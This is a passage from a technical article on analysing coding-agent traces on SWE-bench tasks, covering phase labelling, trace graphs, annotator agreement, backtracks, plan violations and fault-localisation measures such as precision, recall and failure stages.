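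2. Creating or changing a file is patching, unless the file is a test. Writing a test is localisation before the first patch and validation after it.
3. Reading or searching with `grep`, `cat`, `find` or `ls` is localisation. The exception is reading a test file after a patch, which is validation.
4. Running `python` or `pytest` is localisation before the first patch and validation after it.
5. Any other action is general.

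The second rule also applies when a command that normally reads files is used to write one. `cat units.py` displays a file, but `cat > units.py` replaces its contents, so the program treats it as an edit.

Jyu and colleagues reproduce a run that illustrates the fourth rule, in which the agent worked on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy. The agent wrote a script that triggered the bug, ran it before making any change, and ran it again after the patch. The same command appears in the analysis as both localisation and validation.

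These rules need no language model and give the same answer every time, but they can get an agent's purpose wrong. If an agent reopens the source file to check its own edit, the rules label that step localisation, as though the agent were still looking for the fault. A more serious error can occur if the program does not recognise a reproduction script as a test. Creating the script would then count as a patch under the second rule, and every later run of `python` or `pytest` would count as validation, even if the agent had not yet touched the faulty code. Because so many later labels depend on the first patching label, it is worth checking by hand in a sample of traces.

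### Two runs on one Django bug

The labels are more useful when the analyst can see how the actions connect. Liu and colleagues turn each trace into a graph called a Graphectory. Each node is a distinct action, identified by its command and arguments. If the agent repeats an action, its node gains another entry for the step, its outcome and its output. Temporal edges connect each action to the next. Structural edges connect a directory to a file inside it, or a file to a block of its code, when the agent visits both.

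The phases also summarise the run. Under the rules above, the six steps of the invented size-parsing run are L, L, L, P, V, V, which can be shortened to L₃PV₂, where each subscript counts consecutive repeats. Liu and colleagues use this notation to compare two runs on a task called django-10973. Both runs used SWE-agent, one with the model Devstral-Small and the other with DeepSeek-V3, and both passed with almost the same patch.

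The run with Devstral-Small went as follows:

| Steps | Action | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Narrow the search to the file `client.py` | L |
| 5 | Create a reproduction test | L |
| 6–8 | Edit several places in `client.py` | P |
| 9–10 | Try the same edit twice, failing both times | P |
| 11 | View `client.py` again | L |
| 12 | Edit a different block of the file | P |
| 13 | Run the reproduction test | V |
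| 14–15 | Submit | General |

Without the general steps, the sequence is L₅P₅LPV. The return from P to L at step 11 is a backtrack, a move to an earlier phase. It came straight after a failed edit, which suggests that the agent needed to look at the code again.

The run with DeepSeek-V3 is labelled L₆P. The agent took six steps to find `client.py`, edited it once and submitted. There is no V because the agent ran no tests and only reasoned about unusual inputs, although SWE-agent's instructions include reproducing the error and checking that it has gone. The V in the other run stands for a single reproduction test. Neither agent ran the project's existing tests.

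Liu and colleagues compute six measures from the graph, most of them simple counts of nodes and edges. Loop count is the number of times the agent repeats an earlier action. A run of n steps has n − 1 temporal edges, and every step either adds a node or repeats one, so:

loop count = temporal edges − nodes + 1

The Devstral-Small run has 14 temporal edges and 13 nodes, which gives a loop count of 2. One loop is the repeated failed edit and the other is the return to `client.py`. The DeepSeek-V3 run has 8 edges and 9 nodes, so its loop count is 0.

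Structural breadth is the largest number of structural edges leaving any one node. It measures how widely the agent searched from a single place. The DeepSeek-V3 run has a breadth of 2 because the agent opened a directory called `postgres`, went back up, and then opened the neighbouring `postgresql`, which contained the right file.

Neither loop count nor breadth shows whether the effort was useful. The size-parsing run has a loop count of 1 because the agent reran its script after the repair, as a careful developer would. High breadth can come from a mistaken step, as it did in this run, or from reading related code before deciding on a change. An analyst has to look at the repeated or neighbouring actions to tell whether they were useful.

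The graphs do make those actions easier to find. On average, a trace of three million characters becomes a graph of about 35 nodes and 50 edges, with each node linked to the original text. Jyu and colleagues asked five people to search sets of traces for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. The participants answered 8% of the questions correctly with SWE-agent's text viewer and 84% with the graphs. The test was small, everyone used the graphs after the text viewer, and the questions suited a visual tool.

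### Checking the labels

Labels are judgements, so several people should label the same sample of steps independently before anyone relies on them. The percentage of steps on which they agree is a poor measure by itself. If most steps are exploration, people who guess will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is the version for more than two annotators.

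Sahoo and colleagues had five software engineers and two language models label 200 steps, and obtained a kappa of 0.933. At least two thirds of the annotators agreed on 192 of the steps: 108 exploration, 55 verification, 21 orchestration and 8 implementation. With labels in those proportions, chance agreement is about 41%:

(108/192)² + (55/192)² + (21/192)² + (8/192)² ≈ 0.41

A kappa of 0.933 therefore corresponds to agreement of about 96%. For the implementation label alone, kappa was only 0.713, although the annotators agreed on more than 99% of the steps. When a label has only eight examples, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, so a sample should include enough examples of the rarer labels.

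High agreement between annotators shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that a program can apply them correctly. AgentLens's rules matched the annotators' majority label on 180 of 192 steps (93.8%). The 192 steps exclude eight on which the annotators could not agree, which were presumably the hardest.

Sahoo and colleagues write that their rules tend to label a step exploration when the annotators chose verification, but their figures for each label imply the reverse. The rules found 54 of the 55 steps that the annotators labelled verification, and they also gave that label to nine others. On this sample, the rules would give a count of 63 verification steps instead of 55, making the agents look somewhat more careful than they were.

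The other schemes have weaker checks. For Bouzenia and Pradel's, one researcher did the initial labelling and discussed doubtful cases with the others, so there is no agreement figure. Graphectory's annotators judged which phases a command could serve, which is easier than judging what an agent was doing at a particular step. Mehtiyev and Assunção report 18 failures in 9,374 traces, but that is not an error rate for individual labels. Anyone who applies one of these schemes to a new agent should label a few hundred of its steps by hand and compare them with the scheme's labels. Sahoo and colleagues tested their scheme only on OpenHands and warn that other scaffolds may need new rules for their tools.

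### Bundled commands, missing steps and hidden reasoning

Agents often put several commands in one action. An agent might edit a file and test it with a single line:

```bash
sed -i 's/factor = value/factor = 1/' units.py && pytest
```

If an action patches code and then runs a test, a program that reads only the first command will label it as patching and miss the test. Liu and colleagues split such actions before labelling them, and Jyu and colleagues do this with a parser for Bash, the usual Linux command line. Splitting raises the number of actions, so the total no longer equals the number of calls to the model. Conversely, Claude Code can log one reply from the model as several events. *Roller* merges these so that they do not count as separate steps.

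Missing traces can bias a comparison of agents. Jyu and colleagues found that 27 of 4,000 runs had left an empty trace, and 26 of those came from OpenHands with DeepSeek-R1, a model that often failed to reply in the required format. Leaving those runs out would hide one of that agent's main weaknesses. An analyst should report how many traces are missing for each agent and count those runs in its pass rate.

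Part of a run may also be in another file. In one of Go's sample traces, one step records that the scaffold has summarised the context, but the summary is in a separate file. Sub-agents cause a similar gap, because *Roller* leaves their steps out of the main trace when it records their calls separately. If an agent hands its testing to a sub-agent, the main trace may appear to go straight from patching to submission. Before recording that validation is missing, the analyst should check whether the agent delegated any work.

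Reasoning is the part of a trace most likely to be incomplete. Some providers encrypt or redact it, or return only a summary. When *Roller* converts a Claude Code log, it copies plain-text reasoning and leaves redacted reasoning in the original file, so an empty field in the converted trace doesn't mean the model did no reasoning. Missing reasoning doesn't affect labels based on commands and files, but Bouzenia and Pradel also labelled whether each action followed from the preceding thought, which nobody can do reliably from a summary. Even complete reasoning may misdescribe why the agent acted, which matters most when an analyst is auditing a run for shortcuts.

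## Reconstructing the agent's decision path

Labels on single steps show how much an agent searched, edited or tested, but the order of those steps shows its strategy. Some researchers merge many traces into one map of the paths agents take. Others reduce each trace to a short sequence, then compare successful runs with failed ones.

### One map for five agents

Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, a revision of their 2025 study, drew a single flow graph for five agents. They built it in four stages:

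1. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a short summary of each step, such as "Present bug report about InheritDocstrings".
2. Several people independently reviewed and corrected the summaries, and a third reviewer settled disagreements.
3. The researchers merged steps with the same purpose into one node. A browser search in one agent and a call to an internal search tool in another both became "special commands/APIs". Rare but critical steps kept their own nodes.
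4. They checked the nodes against each agent's source code and documentation, then drew an arrow for each transition and recorded how many of the agents take it.

The agents share a broad order of understanding the project, gathering context, patching and testing. They differ most in how they arrive at a final patch:

| Agent | Route to the final patch | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Refines one patch | Writes tests after patching |
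| OpenHands | Refines one patch | Writes tests after patching; can search with a browser |
| AutoCodeRover | Refines one patch | Restructures the code and searches it by keyword |
| Agentless | Samples several patches and ranks them | Restructures the code and searches it by keyword |
| MASAI | Samples several patches, refines and ranks them | Writes a test template before patching |

When an agent refines one patch, the trace is a single sequence of attempts, and the important decisions are what to change after each result. An agent that samples many patches may write a correct one but choose another, so the analyst needs the discarded candidates and the ranking as well as the submitted patch.

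The table does not separate fixed workflows from open processes. A fixed workflow such as Agentless makes experiments easier, because a researcher can change one stage and leave the others alone. The table also shows only one order of work for each agent, but an open-process agent's order varies from one bug to the next. For example, the table shows SWE-agent writing its tests after patching, but in the Devstral-Small run on django-10973 it wrote a reproduction test before its first edit.

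Ceka and colleagues counted the arrows entering each node (its in-degree) to find the core of the map. "Special commands/APIs" had eight, "provide context" and "select important classes/funcs" had six each, "filter patches" had five and "edit snippet" had four. They grouped the nodes with the highest counts by function into three core components: localisation, patch generation and reproduction testing.

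In-degree is a rough guide to importance because it counts how many different nodes lead to a step, not how often agents perform it. A step that every run performs a dozen times could have an in-degree of one. In-degree also depends on how tools are merged, since a node that combines several tools also combines their incoming arrows. The case for localisation is still strong, because the three nodes with the highest in-degree all concern finding and gathering code. The counts support reproduction testing less, since none of the five reported nodes is a step that writes a test. Bouzenia and Pradel found that the first version of AutoCodeRover typically had no such step, although a later extension called SpecRover added one.

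### Actions over the course of a run

Bouzenia and Pradel studied 2,822 steps in 120 traces, 40 from each of three agents. RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, worked on Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. AutoCodeRover and OpenHands worked on Python bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. About ten runs per agent succeeded. Across all three agents, the most common actions were generating a fix (23%), running tests (20%), explaining (20%) and exploring (18%).

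Because runs differ in length, Bouzenia and Pradel converted each step's position to a percentage of its run. Step 10 of 40 and step 5 of 20 both fall at 25%. The agents then show different schedules:

| Agent | Mean length | Earlier part of the run | Later part of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 34 steps | First 20%: half the actions are fixes and tests | After that: 70% are fixes and tests |
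| OpenHands | 29 steps | First 20%: half are exploring and searching | Last 20%: 75% are fixing, reproducing and testing |
| AutoCodeRover | 6 steps | First half: searching, locating and explaining | Second half: 30% locating, 20% fixing |

RepairAgent began proposing fixes almost immediately, while OpenHands spent longer reading. The AutoCodeRover figures are coarse because half of its runs had five steps or fewer, and each step in a five-step run covers 20% of the timeline.

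An average schedule can conceal loops, so Bouzenia and Pradel also counted every sequence of four consecutive actions. The invented size-parsing run contains three such sequences:

- search → explore → reproduce → generate fix
- explore → reproduce → generate fix → run tests
- reproduce → generate fix → run tests → run tests

In RepairAgent's successful runs, the common sequences alternated between fixing and reading or explaining code, while its failed runs contained long strings of fixes. Failed OpenHands runs had more repeated searching, or cycles of testing and fixing with no other steps in between.

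These counts give long loops a lot of weight. An agent that proposes 20 fixes in a row produces 17 copies of the sequence "fix, fix, fix, fix", so one stuck run can outweigh several ordinary ones. Counting each sequence at most once per run would avoid this, although longer runs would still have more chances to contain a given sequence.

A repeated label can also mean different things in different scaffolds. Bouzenia and Pradel list repeated fixing without testing as an undesirable pattern in OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. RepairAgent's scaffold requires a test after every fix, so a string of fixes in its traces means that repeated attempts failed, but the agent received feedback on each one.

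### Links between thoughts, actions and results

Bouzenia and Pradel also labelled about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring elements in the traces. They asked whether each action carried out the thought before it, how each thought and action related to the previous one, and whether each result influenced what came next.

All three agents repeated actions more often in failed runs than in successful ones, and the result of an action more often did not affect the next one. For RepairAgent, 11.3% of actions in failed runs repeated the previous one, compared with 5.3% in successful runs. The result did not affect the next action 6.5% of the time in failed runs and 0.9% in successful ones.

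A step is misaligned when its action does not carry out the thought before it. On a bug called Compress_13, RepairAgent's thought was to refine a plausible fix, but its action submitted an empty one. The correct patch was available by step 6, but this mismatch prolonged the run until step 38. At least one misaligned step appeared in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs, but in only one of its 10 successful runs. Bouzenia and Pradel conclude that even rare misalignments correlate strongly with failure.

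That comparison ignores the length of the runs. Failed RepairAgent runs averaged 40 steps, which was also the agent's limit, while successful runs averaged 22. A longer run has more chances to contain a misaligned step. If each step has the same probability r of being misaligned, the chance of finding at least one in n steps is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a misaligned step | 1 of 10 (10%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
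| Mean length | 22 steps | 40 steps |
| Misaligned steps | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Expected share of runs with a misaligned step if r is 1.4% in both groups | 27% | 43% |

The difference in misalignment between failed and successful runs is fourfold when counted by run, but less than twofold when counted by step. Even the smaller difference is based on very little data, because 0.8% of the roughly 220 steps in the successful runs is about two steps, both in the same run. If the successful runs had the same 1.4% rate as the failed ones, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that at most one of the ten contained a misaligned step. The RepairAgent traces therefore do not establish that misalignment is linked to failure.

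The other two agents provide somewhat better evidence. OpenHands had misalignment rates of 1.0% in successful runs and 3.5% in failed ones. AutoCodeRover had none in successful runs and 4.8% in failed ones, and the two groups of runs were about equally long. If its successful runs had the same 4.8% rate, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no misaligned step in their 60 or so steps. A link between misalignment and failure is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger sample. Misalignment may contribute to failure, but an agent that is already stuck may also be more likely to lose track of its plan.

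Run length can also distort per-step rates. In RepairAgent's successful runs, 26.1% of actions changed direction, for instance from testing a patch to searching the code, against 16.7% in failed runs. Bouzenia and Pradel take this as a sign that such changes often help. But failed runs were much longer on average, so they contained slightly more changes of direction, about 6.5 per run against 5.5 in successful runs.

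### Phase sequences in 4,000 runs

Liu and colleagues used far more runs and a coarser description. Their 4,000 Graphectory runs paired SWE-agent and OpenHands with each of four models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-Small and Claude Sonnet 4. Each pair attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. To compare strategies, they ignored how many steps each phase took. For example, they shortened the description of the Devstral-Small run on django-10973 from L₅P₅LPV to LPLPV.

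The average run had 8.39 phase changes, and the longest had 188. Most runs began with localisation. With the same model, SWE-agent usually left localisation early and settled into short cycles of patching and validation, while OpenHands kept searching for longer. Successful runs almost always ended in validation, while failed runs often ended in localisation or patching.

Liu and colleagues then looked for sequences shared by at least 30% of the runs in each group, allowing other phases in between. These are the main ones for SWE-agent on tasks of medium difficulty, where a subscript gives the minimum number of steps in a phase:

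| Model | Solved tasks | Unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small | L P V P V | L₂ P V P V P V |
| DeepSeek-V3 | L P V | L P V P V |
| DeepSeek-R1 | L P V | L P V P V |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | L₆ P V L V | L₇ P V L V |

For the first three models, the failed runs typically included an extra round of patching and validation. For Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four, successful and failed runs had almost identical sequences, so the order of phases does not explain why it succeeded or failed on these tasks.

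Dropping the step counts can also hide serious problems. In one run, SWE-agent with Devstral-Small tried and failed to edit the same file 183 times before it reached its cost limit. In a phase sequence, all 183 attempts become a single P. Analysts should therefore report the number of steps in each phase along with the sequence.

### Backtracks and plan violations

The three phases allow six transitions. Liu and colleagues treat L→P and P→V as the normal order, L→V as a shortcut, and P→L, V→P and V→L as backtracks. Backtracks were more common in failed runs, but successful runs contained many too. Claude Sonnet 4 moved back and forth between localisation and validation especially often in both scaffolds.

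Under the labelling rules, running a test counts as validation only after the first patch, so an L→V transition usually follows an edit. The agent has typically reread the source code and then tested its change, so "shortcut" is a misleading term for this transition.

Liu and colleagues use the outcome of the last action to interpret a backtrack. If it failed, they attribute the backtrack to faulty reasoning or tool use, and if it succeeded, they treat the return as normal work. SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 produced both kinds on a SymPy bug:

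| Transition | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| P→L | Fixed a syntax error, then reread the code for other bugs |
| L→V | Ran its reproduction script again |
| V→P | Saw that the bug was still there and edited the code again |

Their method marks the last transition as a sign of inefficient reasoning, because the earlier edit had not fixed the bug. But a careful developer would also return to the code after a failed test. Any inefficiency was in the earlier edit. This agent went on to solve the task, whereas one that saw the failed test and submitted anyway would have avoided the backtrack but left the bug in place.

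A plan violation is a departure from the order in the scaffold's instructions. SWE-agent's instructions amount to localisation (L), patching (P) and validation (V), in that order. A run may revisit a phase, so LPLPV complies. PLV violates the plan because it starts with patching, and LPL violates it because it never reaches validation. The DeepSeek-V3 run on django-10973, L₆P, skipped validation but still produced a passing patch.

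Liu and colleagues reran SWE-agent three times on 153 tasks where it had shown problems such as loops, and kept the 86 where the problem recurred at least twice. The share with plan violations was 37% for Devstral-Small, 53% for DeepSeek-R1 and 74% for DeepSeek-V3, and half of the 86 overall. Because the tasks were selected for recurring problems, we can infer little about ordinary runs from these rates.

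They then added a monitor that blocked steps that violated the plan or continued a loop, and sent the agent a corrective message. Violations fell to between 9% and 18%, and the share of solved tasks rose by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. However, the comparison favours the monitor, because without the monitor a task counted as solved only if all its problematic reruns succeeded. The monitor also broke up loops and warned agents that had stayed too long in one phase, so the gain cannot be credited to following the plan.

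### Evidence from newer models

Most of these runs used models from 2023 to 2025. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) raises another objection, that the early trace studies cannot separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Bouzenia and Pradel's three agents, for instance, each used a different model. Two larger studies from 2026 compare many newer models in the same scaffold.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 154,000 runs of 38 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same pass rate on SWE-bench Verified but tested their work differently. Opus wrote its own small tests from early on, made most of its edits mid-run and turned to the project's existing tests in the second half. Gemini relied on its own tests almost throughout and ran the existing ones only near the end.

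Gupta and colleagues also measured how close the code was to a known correct patch after each step. For a correct patch S, the distance is:

D = 1 − (changes in S that the agent has made / all changes in S)

They measure D as the distance to the closest of several verified patches. In the size-parsing run, D would stay at 1 until the agent adds the missing line at step 4, then drop to 0. Backtracking here means that D rises above its lowest value so far because the agent has undone part of a correct repair. Liu and colleagues also count rereading a file after an edit as a backtrack, but this leaves D unchanged. A correct repair unlike any of the verified patches would wrongly get a high D.

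On SWE-bench Verified, Opus and Gemini had equal pass rates, and both usually wrote their patch in a single edit (70% of runs for Opus, 77% for Gemini). But Gemini's average backtracking peaked at 0.047, more than three times Opus's 0.014. In one case, Gemini deliberately reverted an edit, found a second bug and solved the task. On the longer tasks of DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also had equal pass rates, and both backtracked very little. But the typical GPT-5.6 Sol run was halfway to a correct patch after 41% of its length, compared with 69% for Grok.

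Some of the differences between model families may come from the scaffold's instructions. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models a numerical target, such as making at least 50 tool calls, but simply told Gemini and Grok to use tools as much as possible. They also adapted the tools to suit each family.

In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models. They found 60 pairs of agents with the same scaffold and pass rates within one percentage point of each other, then compared the agents in each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. In 58 pairs, the agents differed clearly on at least three measures. Repeated runs of the same agent differed this much in less than 1% of comparisons.

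The number of actions an agent takes does not consistently rise or fall from one model generation to the next. On 110 shared tasks, the average fell from 47 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 33 with Opus 4.8, then rose to 48 with Opus 5. In the GPT series, it fell from 24 with GPT-5.4 to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning setting can matter as much as the model. Raising it from low to its highest level increased the number of actions Opus 4.8 took in Claude Code from 31 to 54. The share of runs in which the agent tried to review its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%.

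Scaffold and model also interact. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) sorts 126 agent configurations into five types by the shape of their traces. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold produces short, simple runs with weak models and longer ones with strong models, so the scaffold alone does not predict the path. Training can also pass habits from one model to another. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares ten agents and finds that the most similar pair is Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a smaller model trained to imitate it.

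Newer models also edit files differently, which can break older labelling rules. GPT-5.6 Sol makes 72% of its recognised edits by running short Python scripts. Liu and colleagues' rules treat `python` as localisation (L) until the first patch, so a program that misses such an edit may label an entire successful run L. Before comparing newer agents with the 4,000 Graphectory runs, an analyst should check that the program finds the edits that produced the final patch.

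### Finding changes of direction

When two agents reach the same result by different paths, an analyst may want to know where the paths diverged. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a tool that aligns two runs and marks actions that appear in only one of them or in a different order. On django-10973, the tool would mark the reproduction test that Devstral-Small wrote and DeepSeek-V3 did not. The analyst would still have to judge whether that difference mattered.

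Badertdinov and Golubev warn against treating patterns of commands as evidence of a model's problem-solving strategy. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) instead divides the run into phases according to the agent's hypotheses about the bug. It defines a phase as the steps that follow from one checkable hypothesis about the cause, its location or the change required. The phase ends when the agent adopts another hypothesis or the run stops.

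In the size-parsing run, the agent suspects at step 3 that `factor` has no value when the text contains no unit. It reproduces the crash, edits the code and tests the result on that basis, so steps 3 to 6 form one phase instead of three. Grouping steps by hypothesis also separates two kinds of V→P backtrack. If a test fails because of a typo in the patch, the agent can correct it and keep its hypothesis. If the test shows that the suspected cause was wrong, the agent needs a new hypothesis. The sequence of L, P and V is the same in both cases, so telling them apart usually requires the agent's written reasoning, which a trace may lack.

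## Measuring how the agent locates the bug

Phase labels show when an agent was searching, but not whether it was getting closer to the fault. To measure that, an analyst compares the code that the agent opened and edited with the code that the developers changed. This separates failed runs that never reached the faulty code from those that reached it and then repaired it incorrectly.

### Search strategies in traces

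Agents have five main ways of finding a fault, and a single run often combines several. Some of these methods rely on a stack trace (the list of unfinished function calls that a program prints when it crashes) or on the call graph (a map of which functions call which).

| Strategy | Example from the size-parsing project | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Search the project for `parse_size` | The report uses different words from the code |
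| Following a stack trace | Open the file and line where the crash occurred | The crash happens far from its cause |
| Walking the call graph | Open `cli.py`, then the function it calls | The agent stops at the caller |
| Running the program | Try `parse_size` on several inputs | The bug needs special conditions, such as a particular screen |
| Recalling a path | Open `units.py` straight away | The file has moved, or the memory is wrong |

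The same command can belong to different strategies. An agent that searches for `parse_size` because the bug report mentions it is doing a keyword search. If it runs the same search after seeing the name in `cli.py`, it is following the call graph. The analyst can usually tell which strategy the agent is using by checking where the name first appeared in the trace.

This check also picks out paths that the agent may have recalled. If an agent opens a file deep in the project before its path has appeared in any report, search or listing, the path came from the model's memory or from a guess. Guesses can be good, because bug reports contain many indirect clues. *BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gives the example of the module name `django.db.models.fields`, which corresponds to a path in the project. The tool attaches the file path to every piece of code it indexes so that it can match such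 clues to files. With its best model, it ranks a correct file first for 86.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

Some issue reports already give the bug's location, so the agent doesn't have to find it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes issues in SWE-bench Verified that spell out the reference patch, including the files to change. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches generated by SWE-agent with GPT-4, in which the issue contained the complete solution in about a third of cases. An analyst should check whether the issue already named the file before crediting an agent with a good search.

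### Measures and a worked example

A hit means the agent's choice matches the reference patch. Researchers count hits for files, functions and lines, but they have to decide what counts as a choice. Opening a file is much weaker evidence than editing it, since an agent may open dozens. The step at which the agent first opens the right file shows how quickly the search went.

Suppose the developers fixed the size-parsing bug by adding `factor = 1` above the loop in `parse_size`, and three agents attempt the same task:

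- Agent A makes the same repair.
- Agent B opens `cli.py` and then `units.py`. It edits `cli.py` to convert plain numbers itself and call `parse_size` only when there is a unit.
- Agent C adds the entry `"": 1` at the start of `FACTORS`. Every string ends with the empty string, so the loop now always gives `factor` a value.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opens `units.py` | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 2 |
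| Edits the right file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edits the right function | Yes | No | No |
| Edits the right lines | Yes | No | Within five lines |
| Result of `parse_size("512")` | 512 | Crash | 512 |

Agent B found the faulty function but repaired its caller, so the command-line tool works while any other code that calls `parse_size("512")` still crashes. Agent C's repair is correct, but it counts as a function miss because `FACTORS` is outside the function.

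When a repair spans several files, or an agent names several candidates, hits become fractions. If Y is the set of files in the reference patch and O is the set that the agent chose:

precision = |O ∩ Y| / |O|

recall = |O ∩ Y| / |Y|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that names four files, including the only right one, has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. Scoring by recall alone therefore favours agents that list many files. In a comparison in *A2Agent* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026), the search tool RepoSearcher had a file recall of 89% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a precision of only 20%.

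Kim and colleagues also measure how often an agent sees the right code and then fails to choose it. If E is the set of locations that the agent explored, the share of correct discoveries that it kept is:

|E ∩ Y ∩ O| / |E ∩ Y|

For Agent B this is 0 at the file level, because it opened `units.py` but edited only `cli.py`. Kim and colleagues analysed existing methods this way and found that in over 40% of each method's failures, the agent had seen a correct location but left it out of its answer. Counting opened files would have scored those runs as hits. Their analysis used a small model, with 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may discard fewer of the correct locations they find.

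The scores also depend on what the agent can do besides search. In the same study, GPT-5 in OpenHands had a file F1 of 3% when it could edit code, and 78% once the researchers removed the editing tools. Presumably the model had started repairing the bug instead of listing locations. In ordinary repair runs, it is safer to infer the locations the agent chose from its edits than from any list it writes.

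### The reference patch as an answer key

The main weakness of these measures is that a bug can have several good repairs, as Agent C's repair shows. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this matters by comparing patches from three agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, with the reference patches for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. A patch matches at a given level if it changes everything that the reference patch changes, even if it also makes other edits. For lines, a patch counts as a near match if it changes all the same blocks of code to within five lines.

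Among the patches that passed the tests, the share that matched varied with the agent and the benchmark:

| Level | Passing patches that matched |
|---|---|
| Files | 92–97% |
| Functions | 21–34% |
| Lines, exactly | 3–8% |
| Lines, near match | 9–13% |

Most of the passing patches did not change every function that the developers changed. Missing one of these functions is therefore poor evidence that an agent failed to find the bug, though missing a file is better evidence.

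The mismatch arises partly because developers often tidy up code while they repair it. In a Pylint task about ignored files, OpenHands changed the method that finds files, and its patch passed. The developers also found the same logic in another function and moved it into a shared helper. An agent that fixes the bug but leaves the duplication does not match the developers' patch.

Agents can also choose a different method from the developers. On a SymPy bug that gave wrong answers when dividing polynomials, SWE-agent added a check for cases where a simplified calculation had altered the value. The developers instead changed a utility that converts fractions to polynomials. Majgaonkar and colleagues conclude that the reference patch is a guide for comparison and should not decide whether a repair succeeded. Comparing each edit with several verified patches, as Gupta and colleagues did, reduces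 the problem but takes more work.

### Failure stages in four models

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, looked for the stage at which failed runs go wrong. They ran four models on SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold of their own. For each failed run, GPT-5.5 acted as a judge. It received the issue, the source files that the developers had changed, the agent's patch and the last part of the trace. It then picked the earliest stage that the agent had not completed correctly. These are the results for their main configuration:

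| Model | Failed tasks out of 500 | Finding the file | Finding the lines | Writing the patch | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 374 | 56.3% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 280 | 44.3% | 8.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 171 | 16.4% | 11.7% | 64.9% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 157 | 16.0% | 16.7% | 60.3% | 7.1% |

Nemotron-3 30B, the smallest model, usually failed to find the file. The two strongest models usually reached the right lines and then wrote a wrong patch.

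The percentages are shares of each model's failures, and stronger models fail less often, so a higher percentage at the patch stage does not mean that they write worse patches. The 30B model failed about 210 tasks at the file stage and the 550B model about 28. At the patch stage, they failed about 121 and 111, but the 550B model reached the right place to patch much more often. If every solved task counts as having reached the right lines, the 30B model solved about 49% of the tasks on which it got that far, and the 550B model about 73%. The larger model was better at both searching and repairing, and it improved more in searching.

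A failure at the file stage can also mean that the agent gave up early. With Nemotron-3 30B, 27.8% of runs ended before the agent had edited any source code. Fan and colleagues switched off planning, a feature that makes the model keep a to-do list. The typical run shrank from 40 turns to five, 68.6% of runs ended without an edit, and the share of failures at the file stage rose to 73.8%. In many of these runs the agent had hardly begun to search, so the result is weak evidence of how well it searches.

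Changing the tools had a similar effect on Mistral Medium 3.5. When it had only a command line instead of dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing, the file-stage share rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. About a third of its runs ended without an edit, up from 1.2% with the dedicated tools. Failure-stage results therefore apply to a model in a particular scaffold.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.5% to 100% of failure stages, depending on the annotator, but this check covered only 50 runs. The judge received only the end of each trace, so it may also have missed early visits to the right file.

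### Failed runs that changed the right files

Majgaonkar and colleagues also found that 73% to 81% of failed patches on SWE-bench Lite had changed the right files, but only 59% to 67% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's abstract gives only the higher range. They conclude from these results that agents often fail at reasoning about the code in detail, not at navigating the project.

That is true of most of the failures, but navigation still made a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, 33% to 41% of failed patches missed at least one of the right files, compared with 4% to 8% of passing ones. Function matches were about half as common in failed patches as in passing ones. These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, and results from Fan and colleagues suggest that navigation causes a smaller share of failures as models improve.

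A system that picks the wrong file can produce a plausible but useless repair. Al Mamun and Uddin describe a Django issue about letting `FilePathField`, a field for choosing files, accept a function that works out the folder when the program runs. Agentless changed the code that writes database migrations so that it could handle functions, but left the field itself unchanged. When the researchers pointed Agentless to the right file, it repaired the field.

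### Twelve small repairs that no agent made

In the data that Mehtiyev and Assunção collected, 55 of the 500 tasks went unsolved by all 19 agents. Twelve of these looked easy because the developers had fixed each one with at most ten line changes, all in one file. OpenAI's reviewers had estimated that each of the twelve repairs would take under an hour, and that four would take under 15 minutes.

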